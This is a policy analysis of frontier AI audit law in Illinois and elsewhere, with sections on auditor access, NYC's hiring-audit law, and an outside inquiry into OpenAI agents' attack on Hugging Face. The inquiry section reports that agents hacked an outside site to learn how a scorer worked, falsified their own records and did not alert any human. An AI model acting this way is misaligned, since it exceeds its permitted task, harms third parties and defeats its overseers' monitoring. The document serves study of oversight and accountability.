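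Most of this work is compliance auditing, which, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights has noted, does not assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The ban on misleading statements may require somewhat more of an auditor. To conclude that a company described its risks fairly, the auditor has to compare its public statements with its test results and understand what the tests can show.

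The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had brought in a few such specialists could probably qualify. The auditor doesn't need a license or the state's approval. The act also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards". American accountants normally use that phrase for the rules on auditing financial statements, which give no guidance on AI models.

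The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But a developer can replace an auditor who writes a critical report, or rehire a friendly one every year. It might also be able to buy consulting services from the same firm, since the act doesn't define "financial interest".

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits make sense for documents worth stealing, but they also make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding a year later, because the company still holds the evidence. The act does not mention staff interviews or access to run the model. An auditor could argue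 that the model is one of the necessary materials, and the company could answer that its test logs are enough.

The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and set out the auditor's methods and the kinds of information used. The penalty clause omits the word "substantially" and makes a developer liable if it fails to comply with its own framework, with a penalty that depends on severity. A generally favorable report that lists two deviations could therefore still give the attorney general grounds for a case. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court.

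The act gives state officials no more of the auditor's report than the public gets. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois emergency-management agency and the attorney general. Both may ask for access to the report, but still with redactions. Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain the rest by other means, because they exempted any unredacted report or auditor's working papers the state holds from the public records law. The obvious way is a subpoena, if the attorney general has a reason to send one.

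The first useful audit report may not come until 2029. The framework duty begins at the same time as the audit duty, so an auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no conduct to examine. The act also sets no date by which the auditor must finish.

### How confident an auditor can be

Two auditors could both write that a company had substantially complied, even if one spent three weeks reading and the other spent six months testing and interviewing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

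| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of one system, company documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
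| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of the models' internal workings, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; broken rules in the areas the auditor examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, relevant internal messages | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
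| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on computing hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, also with investment. They recommend that every frontier developer have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced companies move up to AAL-2 soon. Several work for organizations that evaluate models or might sell audits, so they have an interest in demand for this work. But they are frank about how little the lower levels can establish. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust.

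The Illinois act doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. An auditor there will read the decision records and unredacted documents that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2, but may never access a model, which even an AAL-1 auditor does. In their example of an AAL-2 conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The act clearly requires that confirmation, but it doesn't clearly require the auditor to reproduce the tests.

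Price may push developers toward the weaker kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In Illinois the maximum penalty for a first failure to have an audit is $1 million. A developer that looked only at the money would therefore save little or nothing by choosing AAL-2 over no audit at all, and would do best to buy the cheapest audit that satisfied the law. (A later failure can cost $3 million, which makes skipping the audit less attractive.)

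An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part they examined, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. One form of it, "portfolio blindness", occurs when an auditor studies the best-known model and overlooks riskier ones elsewhere in the company. The agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on unreleased research models, so an auditor who had spent months on the models in ChatGPT could have written an accurate report that contained nothing about the danger.

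Audit conclusions can also go out of date. A company can change a filter, connect a model to a new tool or alter its monitoring settings in an afternoon, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, automatic monitoring of fast-changing ones, and certificates that lapse when the conditions behind them change. An annual report can describe how a company makes decisions, but it is a poor guide to what the company's models are doing eleven months later.

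### What a sample can miss

Auditors rarely examine everything. Suppose a developer made 40 safety decisions in a year, such as whether to release a model or waive a test, and 2 of them broke its framework. The auditor picks 10 at random. To miss both violations, the auditor must leave both among the 30 decisions that nobody checks. The chance that the first violation is there is 30 in 40. If it is, 29 unchecked places remain among the other 39 decisions, so the chance of missing both is:

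(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) = 870 / 1,560 ≈ 56 percent

Even an honest and competent auditor is more likely than not to find none of the violations. The result depends heavily on how many decisions the auditor examines and how common violations are.

| Violations among 40 decisions | Decisions the auditor examines | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 56% |
| 2 | 20 | 24% |
| 2 | 30 | 6% |
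| 8 | 10 | 8% |

A modest sample is therefore likely to expose a company that habitually ignores its framework, but will probably miss one that does so twice a year. An audit for catastrophic risk needs to catch those rare violations, since the two exceptions might be the two most dangerous models.

A sensible auditor would focus on the riskier decisions rather than choose purely at random from all 40. If 12 of the 40 concerned the most capable models, and both violations were among them, an auditor who picked all 10 of the sample at random from those 12 would miss both violations only about 1.5 percent of the time. But identifying the risky decisions takes someone who understands the models. This is probably the best practical reason for the Illinois rule on technical expertise, even in an audit that consists mostly of reading.

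Sampling from a company's list of safety decisions can't reveal decisions missing from the list. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue, and they probably didn't record that choice as a safety decision under the company's framework. If they didn't, an auditor could have found it only by reading alerts or talking to the engineers.

### How much access an auditor needs

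Developers resist giving outsiders access to their models because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors lose without that access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, each answering one question about another model. They varied how much of the target model's inner workings the auditor could see, how much data it had, and how large the auditing network was. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

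In one task the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort cases into two categories) for it to examine. Access to a model's internal layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditing network was reasonably large. The difference between the groups shows up in the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

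Access mattered far more when the developer might cheat. This task used 1,500 small classifiers, and a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor rated a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw numerical score as well raised the auditor's result by 0.08 on average. Adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer then added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

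The last task, scored the same way, was to tell whether a language model was lying. It used four openly available models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers scored 0.90. An auditor with access to one layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Access to one layer therefore provided nearly all the benefit, which leaves some room to negotiate between a developer reluctant to give access and an auditor who wants a lot of it.

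Those high scores came from the type of lie the auditor had trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tried other types, the average score for an auditor with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one type of lie, extra access made the results worse. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing therefore tells the reader little, unless the auditor also explains which kinds of lies the detector can recognize.

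The cheating task is the most relevant to Illinois, because a compliance auditor works largely from evidence that the developer supplies. If that evidence is only a table of final test scores, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the company ran the tests it describes on the model it released. The experiment probably makes the auditor's position look somewhat worse than it is, because the classifiers were tiny and the experiment did not simulate a human auditor's ability to check dates, compare logs and ask an engineer what happened. In other respects it makes the auditor's position look better than it is, because the networks trained on thousands of examples already labeled as honest or false, and a real auditor won't have a labeled set of a company's deceptions.

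Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should decide on access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. The phrase "reasonably necessary" leaves all three to negotiation between the auditor and the company paying for the audit. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests how limited an auditor's access could be. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

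### Whether there are enough auditors

The Illinois audit duty remains contentious among some industry groups, according to the law firm FMG Law. The practical objection is that companies must hire auditors from a profession that hardly exists. No body certified frontier AI auditors when Illinois passed the act, and the Institute for Security and Technology has made a similar complaint about the field's methods. Brundage and colleagues want more auditing, but they concede that no accepted criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI.

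The shortage also threatens auditors' independence. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company they audit but let other team members disclose theirs, because excluding everyone with a stake might leave too few auditors. They also cite a benchmark from other fields that an audit firm shouldn't earn more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees from one client. Staying under 15 percent would take at least seven clients of equal size, and staying under 10 percent would take at least eleven. There may be too few large frontier developers for every auditor to have that many as clients, so a specialist firm would need other business or would depend too heavily on two or three customers.

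Illinois has arguably asked for the kind of audit that needs the fewest new methods. A compliance auditor can use the statute and the company's own framework as criteria. A security firm can check whether the company encrypts its model weights, and a lawyer can check whether the safety committee met before a release. They can subcontract the rest to a model evaluator. Brundage and colleagues expect teams like this, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. The AI Evaluator Forum has written a first standard, AEF-1, covering issues such as conflicts of interest and evaluators' freedom to choose their methods.

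OpenAI and Anthropic will have to pay for audits, yet ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* reports that both supported the bill and that Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez described it as formalizing several measures that leading labs already take voluntarily. This is decent evidence that large developers can accept the duty, though it may equally be evidence that the duty won't change much.

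Supporters can also argue that a legal requirement will create the profession, since few people train for a job that nobody has to hire them to do. California is trying to increase the supply of auditors directly. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). However, the registry doesn't have to be fully operational until January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*), a year after the Illinois duty begins. Illinois could treat registration in California as evidence of competence once it becomes available, though the Illinois act doesn't require that.

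On balance, the objection is wrong about most of what Illinois requires but right about promises that depend on what a model can do. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor with full access to OpenAI's files could have found out who had interpreted the framework, when, and whether anyone had disagreed, which would have been valuable. But if the auditor had accepted OpenAI's interpretation, they would have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that, and a professional certificate would not have given the auditor one.

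### Can a state judge the auditor's work?

The best argument for letting a state without evaluators rely on auditors comes from Brundage and colleagues, who argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep the necessary experts and to keep up with new kinds of models. But they also want public authorities to set minimum standards of competence and independence for auditors, and to punish negligent or misleading audits. Otherwise, they warn, auditing could turn into "compliance theater".

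An official with no technical background can judge much of an audit report. The Illinois act requires the auditor to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the nature of the evidence. An official could learn from this that the auditor interviewed nobody, let the company choose which decisions to examine, or never saw a test log. Comparing reports would also help the attorney general decide whom to question first, for example if one developer's auditor examined 30 decisions and another's examined 5.

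The technical core is harder to judge. An official can't tell whether a set of hacking tests was demanding enough, or whether an auditor should have accepted the company's explanation of a strange result. Redactions make this worse, because companies often have good reason to black out the details an expert would most want to see.

A state could have a different expert repeat part of the audit, a method of inspection that Brundage and colleagues suggest. It wouldn't have to do this often, since an auditor who knows that someone may repeat the work has a reason to be careful. Illinois charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, and that money could arguably pay for the check. The agency would still need the unredacted report and somebody who knew which audits looked doubtful and which expert to hire.

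Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress established that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It sets standards for the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, inspects their work and can discipline them. The AI equivalent would be a nonprofit that could pay more than a government agency. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, because three states wouldn't each have to find their own. Illinois has no such body, and its act penalizes only developers, even if an auditor signs a careless report.

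How auditors are paid probably needs to change as well. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has an incentive to reach the result the developer would prefer. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on such payments insufficient and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Legislators could let the Illinois agency appoint the auditor and bill the developer, much as it already bills developers for its own costs. The agency would then have to choose a good auditor, but that takes far less expertise than doing the audit.

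### Licensed verifiers or resident auditors

Two bills from 2026 would give the government very different roles. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which reached the US House of Representatives on July 23, would rely on licensed verification organizations. Goyal and colleagues cite it as an example of federal proposals to require audits of frontier AI companies.

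Licensing lets a government judge the auditor instead of the model. A small group of experts could thoroughly examine a dozen auditing organizations, but never every model those organizations will audit. The government can also threaten to revoke a license, which gives auditors a stronger incentive than anything in the Illinois act. But a license only shows that an organization was capable of good work when it applied. The organization may still examine a particular developer less carefully than it should, especially if that developer chose it and pays its fees, so whoever grants the licenses has to keep inspecting its work.

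The bill was still a proposal in late November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Whether a federal scheme would displace the state laws is a separate question.

By contrast, California's Assure Act, a bill reported on December 7, 2026, would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). The bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, Washenko reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

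An auditor who works inside the company all year needs to sample much less and can watch decisions as people make them. When OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026, a resident auditor with a right to see security alerts might have heard about it within the week, while a yearly auditor might not have heard until the following winter.

The disadvantage is that auditors who share an office with a developer's staff for years tend to become less independent of them. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. California could reduce the problem by rotating the auditors and paying them through the state.

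If a state could order a company to stop training, it would need technical expertise sooner than it does for a lawsuit. An attorney general can spend months on a case and hire experts during that time. An official who receives a report that an AI agent has reached the internet may have to decide within a day whether to stop training, against the advice of the engineers who built the system and at great cost to the company if the report is trivial. If the official always follows the resident auditor's advice, a private firm will in effect hold the power. Officials who can't follow the technical argument at all will probably never use it. A licensing scheme like the one in the FRONTIER Act could work with a small number of government experts in one place, but California would need its own experts, available at short notice, before it could use the Assure Act's emergency power responsibly.

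## How outside checks have worked in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of AI since July 2023, several years before Illinois's requirement begins. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit of certain software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote, but the law requires little of the auditor. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI voluntarily let three outside researchers examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a much deeper inquiry than the New York law requires.

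### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", roughly software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score or sort candidates and replaces or substantially assists a human decision. An employer that uses one must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these duties, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

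The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio has still complied. SB 53 likewise sets no standard for safeguards.

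### Why so few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 percent of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 percent).

The researchers couldn't show that this was widespread lawbreaking, although it looks that way. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit on its website might have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

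Auditors saw the same loophole. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. They also searched for public audits and found only 19. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition. Some auditors' clients began by asking whether an audit was worth the money.

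Complying with the law often wasn't in an employer's financial interest. Wright and colleagues calculated that an employer that ignored the law risked at most $547,500 a year, the top daily fine for 365 days. An audit that revealed bias could help someone win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' warning that lawyers may advise a company that breaking the law is "less risky" than publishing such evidence. Such advice might also explain why nearly all the results the students found were above 0.8.

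### What the published audits contained

Even a willing employer could struggle to get a good audit. The law binds employers, but the vendor that built the tool usually holds the data, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors often resisted sharing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules also largely leave the auditor to work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor said that, if acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed an even split between men and women.

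For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. A team of six spent hundreds of hours on the work, partly because the city keeps no central collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

About three-quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, and 16 percent used test data. In one report that used test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people. The rules also let an auditor pool real hiring records from several employers, so a company could lawfully publish an audit that contained little or no information about its own hiring.

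Missing data was even more common. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 25 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected every one, it would have advanced 40 of 125 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If it had advanced all 25, the ratio would be 1.04. When Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on the published audits, they found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede the assumption is extreme. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

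An official could notice some of the other defects without knowing any statistics. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the law's definition, because the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, yet 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1. The law also requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86 percent of the audits. But they attribute only a small subset of the problems to employers or auditors who broke the rules, and most came from audits that followed them.

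### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the city agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post by an IT services company. The agency had received only two complaints in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to complain about a hiring tool, and only 3 reached the right place.

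In his summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, DiNapoli adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. According to Wright and colleagues, the law relies on complaints and gives the agency no power to investigate proactively or demand records. But job applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

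The agency found 1 problem and the Comptroller's staff found 17 in the same material, which is the best evidence of how much the agency's own weakness mattered. The Comptroller's staff are government auditors who do not specialize in machine learning. They probably found more because they read more carefully, which a consumer agency could learn to do with a checklist and some training. Some practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed also doubted that the agency was equipped to enforce the law.

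| Failure | Main cause | Would more expertise have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Few employers published audits | Employers decide whether the law covers them | Very little |
| The agency received two complaints in two years | It waited for complaints from people who couldn't see the violation, and misdirected callers | No |
| The agency found 1 problem and the Comptroller at least 17 | Poor review of companies' compliance | Yes, but mostly knowledge of the rules |
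| Auditors couldn't get vendors' data | The law binds employers and not vendors | Very little |
| Audits relied on random, pooled or incomplete data | The rules allowed it | Yes, especially when the city wrote the rules |

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells the bias audits that the law requires and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also told its clients that the agency might become stricter, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action as of mid-2025. No fine under the law had come to light by early December 2026, so the stricter enforcement that lawyers and vendors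 predicted for that year has so far been mostly a promise.

### From thousands of employers to a few developers

State officials who enforce the frontier AI laws have a large advantage over the city because they can easily identify the large frontier developers. Nobody knows how many of New York's employers use a covered hiring tool, but the names of all these developers would fit on one page. If one of them published no safety framework, an innocent explanation would be hard to find. Attorneys general can also subpoena records instead of waiting for complaints.

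Null compliance is still a serious problem for incident reports because developers decide which events qualify. The hiring law's record suggests that companies will use this discretion to avoid disclosures that could expose them to lawsuits.

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors were posting new audits at the same web addresses as old ones, replacing the old ones. Developers may revise their safety frameworks too. An official could save dated copies at almost no cost and use them to prove what a company had promised on the day it released a model.

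Audits of hiring tools failed even though measurement is comparatively easy in that field. Hiring auditors have a standard formula and decades of discrimination law to draw on, yet many produced numbers that nobody could interpret. An auditor of a frontier developer has no agreed formula for risks such as loss of control. Illinois requires auditors to have relevant competence, while New York City asked for little beyond financial independence. But in both places the company hires the auditor, who has wide freedom over method. Gerchick and colleagues describe one firm that reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

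Access will probably cause more trouble in frontier audits than in hiring audits. Once hiring auditors persuade a company to share its data, they have most of what they need. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that frontier auditors may also have to argue for access to the model.

### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

OpenAI gave its outside investigators far more access than most hiring auditors receive. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an evaluation nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16, 2026. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only external investigation of the attack.

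OpenAI eventually gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their step-by-step reasoning, and the contents of the message board the agents had used. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack, so the investigators could not run it.

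OpenAI limited the inquiry to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. That left out the agents' activity in May and their takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators also saw little from before July 7. On July 6, OpenAI had replaced the server that hosted an earlier message board. OpenAI said this erased all the messages there, and it shared only one transcript from before July 6.

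Within those dates, the investigators could answer seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI was using them internally or only testing them;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, in order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to their behavior.

OpenAI asked for the last of these. Under the agreement, the inquiry would not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or how well the company had investigated and planned its repairs. Wijk and colleagues write only that they agreed to these exclusions, while Mission Local reports that they did so "at OpenAI's behest". The inquiry also didn't cover how training had produced the behavior or whether similar incidents had happened before.

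Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures". He is right, and the terms of the investigation made that gap almost inevitable. METR itself wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

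OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, though their private report contained more than 100, and it cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is valuable, but a state official would have to trust it.

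The investigators published their 91-page report on August 26, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement did not cover checking it. Treating the two reports as confirming each other would therefore overstate the support for OpenAI's account.

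### Why it took three visits

The original plan, a single two-day visit, would have produced a much worse report because OpenAI's first selections of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only 3. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied a much larger set of transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that used the board.

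| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | Not yet measured |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30 percent of activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Just over 90 percent of message-board activity |

In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another 6 to a likely author.

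The additional data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. When Cal OES told lawmakers on August 10 that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, even the outside experts still lacked the evidence most relevant to the law's deception category. An excellent state evaluator would probably also have missed the falsification on a single visit to OpenAI in July. A state that sends experts into a company should therefore let them test whether their evidence is complete and return if it isn't.

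The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that it made errors, such as inventing differences between two sets of data, and tended to accept the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis free, an amount within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire basic audit. A state that did the same work would have to pay for the computing or accept it from the company under investigation.

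### What a state could use from the inquiry

The inquiry explains the attack better than OpenAI's outside critics could have. Many of the agents had impossible assignments. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be hacked by the permitted method. The agents worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have submitted its answer and passed.

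The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90 percent joined in. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

Much of this is useful to a regulator, but the inquiry has almost nothing on what OpenAI's managers did.

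| What a regulator might ask | What the inquiry provides |
|---|---|
| Did agents falsify their records? | Clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, all of it small in scale |
| Did a publicly available model take part? | Yes, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual filters against hacking turned off |
| Did the agents mean to deceive people? | Only rare and weak signs of it, from a scan that could have missed stronger ones |
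| Did OpenAI respond properly to the warnings in June and early July? | Outside the agreed questions |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards match its published promises? | Outside the agreed questions |
| Did the agents attack anyone else? | Outside the agreed questions, except for targets they used to reach Hugging Face |

California's lawsuit depends heavily on the unanswered questions, especially whether OpenAI failed to carry out monitoring it had promised, as the state alleges. The attorney general can't answer them by citing the inquiry. He could call the three investigators as witnesses to what the agents did, and demand the transcripts so that his own expert can check the investigators' work.

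The inquiry also gives him good questions to put to OpenAI under oath. Wijk and colleagues mark which facts they confirmed and which they took from the company. For example, OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6, a period for which they had almost no records. A lawyer could ask who checked that, and how. If OpenAI had reported the agents' activity to a state in early July, officials could also have asked the company to copy the old message board before replacing the server.

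### Whether a developer would agree again

The investigators would have had none of this if OpenAI had refused them access. METR took no payment apart from the free computing, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that its work depends on good relationships with developers. They write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

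Other developers will also have noticed that California sued OpenAI less than twelve weeks after the report came out. Their lawyers might advise them to investigate privately or to agree to even narrower questions.

A state could remove that choice by requiring an outside investigation after any serious incident and setting the questions itself. Investigators could then ask about managers as well as models, and the company couldn't choose the dates. But the state would need to know which questions to set and find people able to do the work. METR might hesitate to accept an appointment if its findings would become evidence against developers whose cooperation it needs elsewhere, and few other organizations have investigated anything on this scale.

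## Borrowing expertise from federal evaluators

A state that can't find independent investigators could turn to the federal government, which already employs people to test frontier models. Developers don't pay these evaluators, who work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By November 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its agreements and published tests carry the older name.

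### What CAISI can do

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts different funds. Either sum is small for the job. Brundage and colleagues estimated that one moderately deep audit of a developer would cost $1 million or more, so CAISI's whole annual budget would pay for at most 10 audits, or 15 by the higher figure.

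NIST doesn't give staff numbers on the center's web page, but ABC News calls the center "tiny" and reports that staff have left. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, as Johnson reported. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

CAISI's access to models is much better than its finances. It tests them under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 and that the two older agreements have been renegotiated. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release, and developers may supply versions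 with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need versions that don't refuse requests to find out how much a model could help with a weapon, because released models refuse most such requests. None of the three state laws gives officials a right to such versions.

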